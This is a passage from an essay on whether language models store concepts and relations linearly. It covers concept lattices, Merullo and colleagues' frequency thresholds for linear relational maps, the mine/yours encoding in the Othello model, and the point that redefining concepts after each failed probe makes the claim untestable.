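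Requiring birds to fly would exclude penguins, so in practice the method replaces strict thresholds with degrees of membership. Its main theorem is that the directions and thresholds produce a lattice. We learn little about language models from this, because any table of objects and yes/no attributes produces a lattice, even if its entries are random. The proposal depends on whether the lattice in a model's vectors matches a sensible hierarchy.

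The tests use five domains from WordNet, a database of word meanings, including animals, plants and events. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o generated them and labeled which objects have them. Agreement with those labels could partly reflect associations that language models share, including mistaken ones.

### Relations between facts

Linking *France* to *Paris* takes more than a position along a line. In the word2vec analogies, the link was an offset that should be the same for every country. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested a more flexible version,

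$$o \approx W s + b$$

where $s$ is the token vector of the subject at a middle layer, and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. An offset is the special case in which the matrix $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged. They estimated one $W$ and one $b$ for each relation from eight examples, by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect $o$.

To score a relation, they used the fitted map to edit a subject so that the model would output another subject's answer. For example, an edit to *Miles Davis* should change the instrument the model outputs for him from the trumpet to the guitar. They counted a relation as nearly linear if more than 90% of such edits worked.

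Whether a relation reached that level depended strongly on how often its subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. The average number of co-occurrences needed was about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Published checkpoints of the OLMo models show that their thresholds were about the same early and late in training. Across relations, the correlation between co-occurrence and the success of the edits was 0.82. Lee and colleagues give the example of country to capital, which is frequent and linear, and contrast it with company to chief executive, which is less frequent and for which the method found no linear representation.

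The edits seem to measure more than how well the model knows the facts, even though models also answer questions about frequent facts more accurately. For the relation between stars and constellations, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. Each star had appeared with its constellation only 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls these facts in some other way, which one linear map doesn't capture.

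The thresholds come from only three models, and relations differ in more than frequency. Companies change chief executives more often than countries change capitals, so the training data contain several chief executives for the same company. Merullo and colleagues also left out associations like gender. A model may associate *pilot* with men, but *pilot* doesn't lead to the word *man* the way *France* leads to *Paris*. We therefore can't infer from their thresholds how much text a gender direction needs.

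### When a defence makes the claim untestable

A defender of the strong claim can reply that a probe failed because researchers trained it to detect the wrong concept. The best example is the Othello model, where linear probes were poor at classifying pieces as black or white but almost perfect at classifying them as "mine" or "yours".

The relation between the two definitions explains how this can happen. Let $y$ be $+1$ if a piece belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be $+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The piece is black when $y \times p = 1$. A linear probe computes $f(y, p) = b + uy + wp$, and for any choice of weights

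$$f(1, 1) + f(-1, -1) = f(1, -1) + f(-1, 1) = 2b$$

A linear probe for black pieces would need both values on the left to be positive and both in the middle to be negative, which is impossible. So a model that stores $y$ and $p$ as two linear features will appear nonlinear when probed for colour.

The same defence partly works for weekdays. Although identifying the day requires a plane, one direction is enough to tell whether it is Monday. Projecting onto the Monday direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. Gupta and colleagues found spokes rather than a continuous dial, which makes this description more plausible. But seven separate yes/no concepts leave out the order of the days, and the cosine of 0.62 between neighbouring days is far from the near-zero values usually assumed in superposition.

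Another defence is to widen the meaning of "linear". Engels and colleagues themselves say that the circle is linear in that it lies in a plane, and nonlinear only in that one dimension isn't enough. Under this wider meaning, the token vector is a sum of parts that lie in small subspaces instead of along single directions.

This wider claim rules out more when it allows fewer dimensions. Any seven vectors fit in a six-dimensional subspace after we subtract their average, so the claim that the seven days lie in a subspace is informative only if that subspace has fewer than six dimensions. The claim that two dimensions are enough could easily have been false. Similarly, the vectors for 100 numbers always fit in 99 dimensions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix uses at most nine.

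Redefining a concept has no such limit. For any direction $w$, we can define a concept as "whatever makes $w \cdot h$ large", and that concept is linear by construction. If defenders may choose a new definition after every failed probe, no result can count against their claim. The claim stays testable if they state the new definition and the number of dimensions before testing on new data.

Redefining the pieces as "mine" and "yours" is reasonable even without the probe's results, because both players follow the same rules. Whether a move is legal depends on which pieces belong to the player making it, not on their color.
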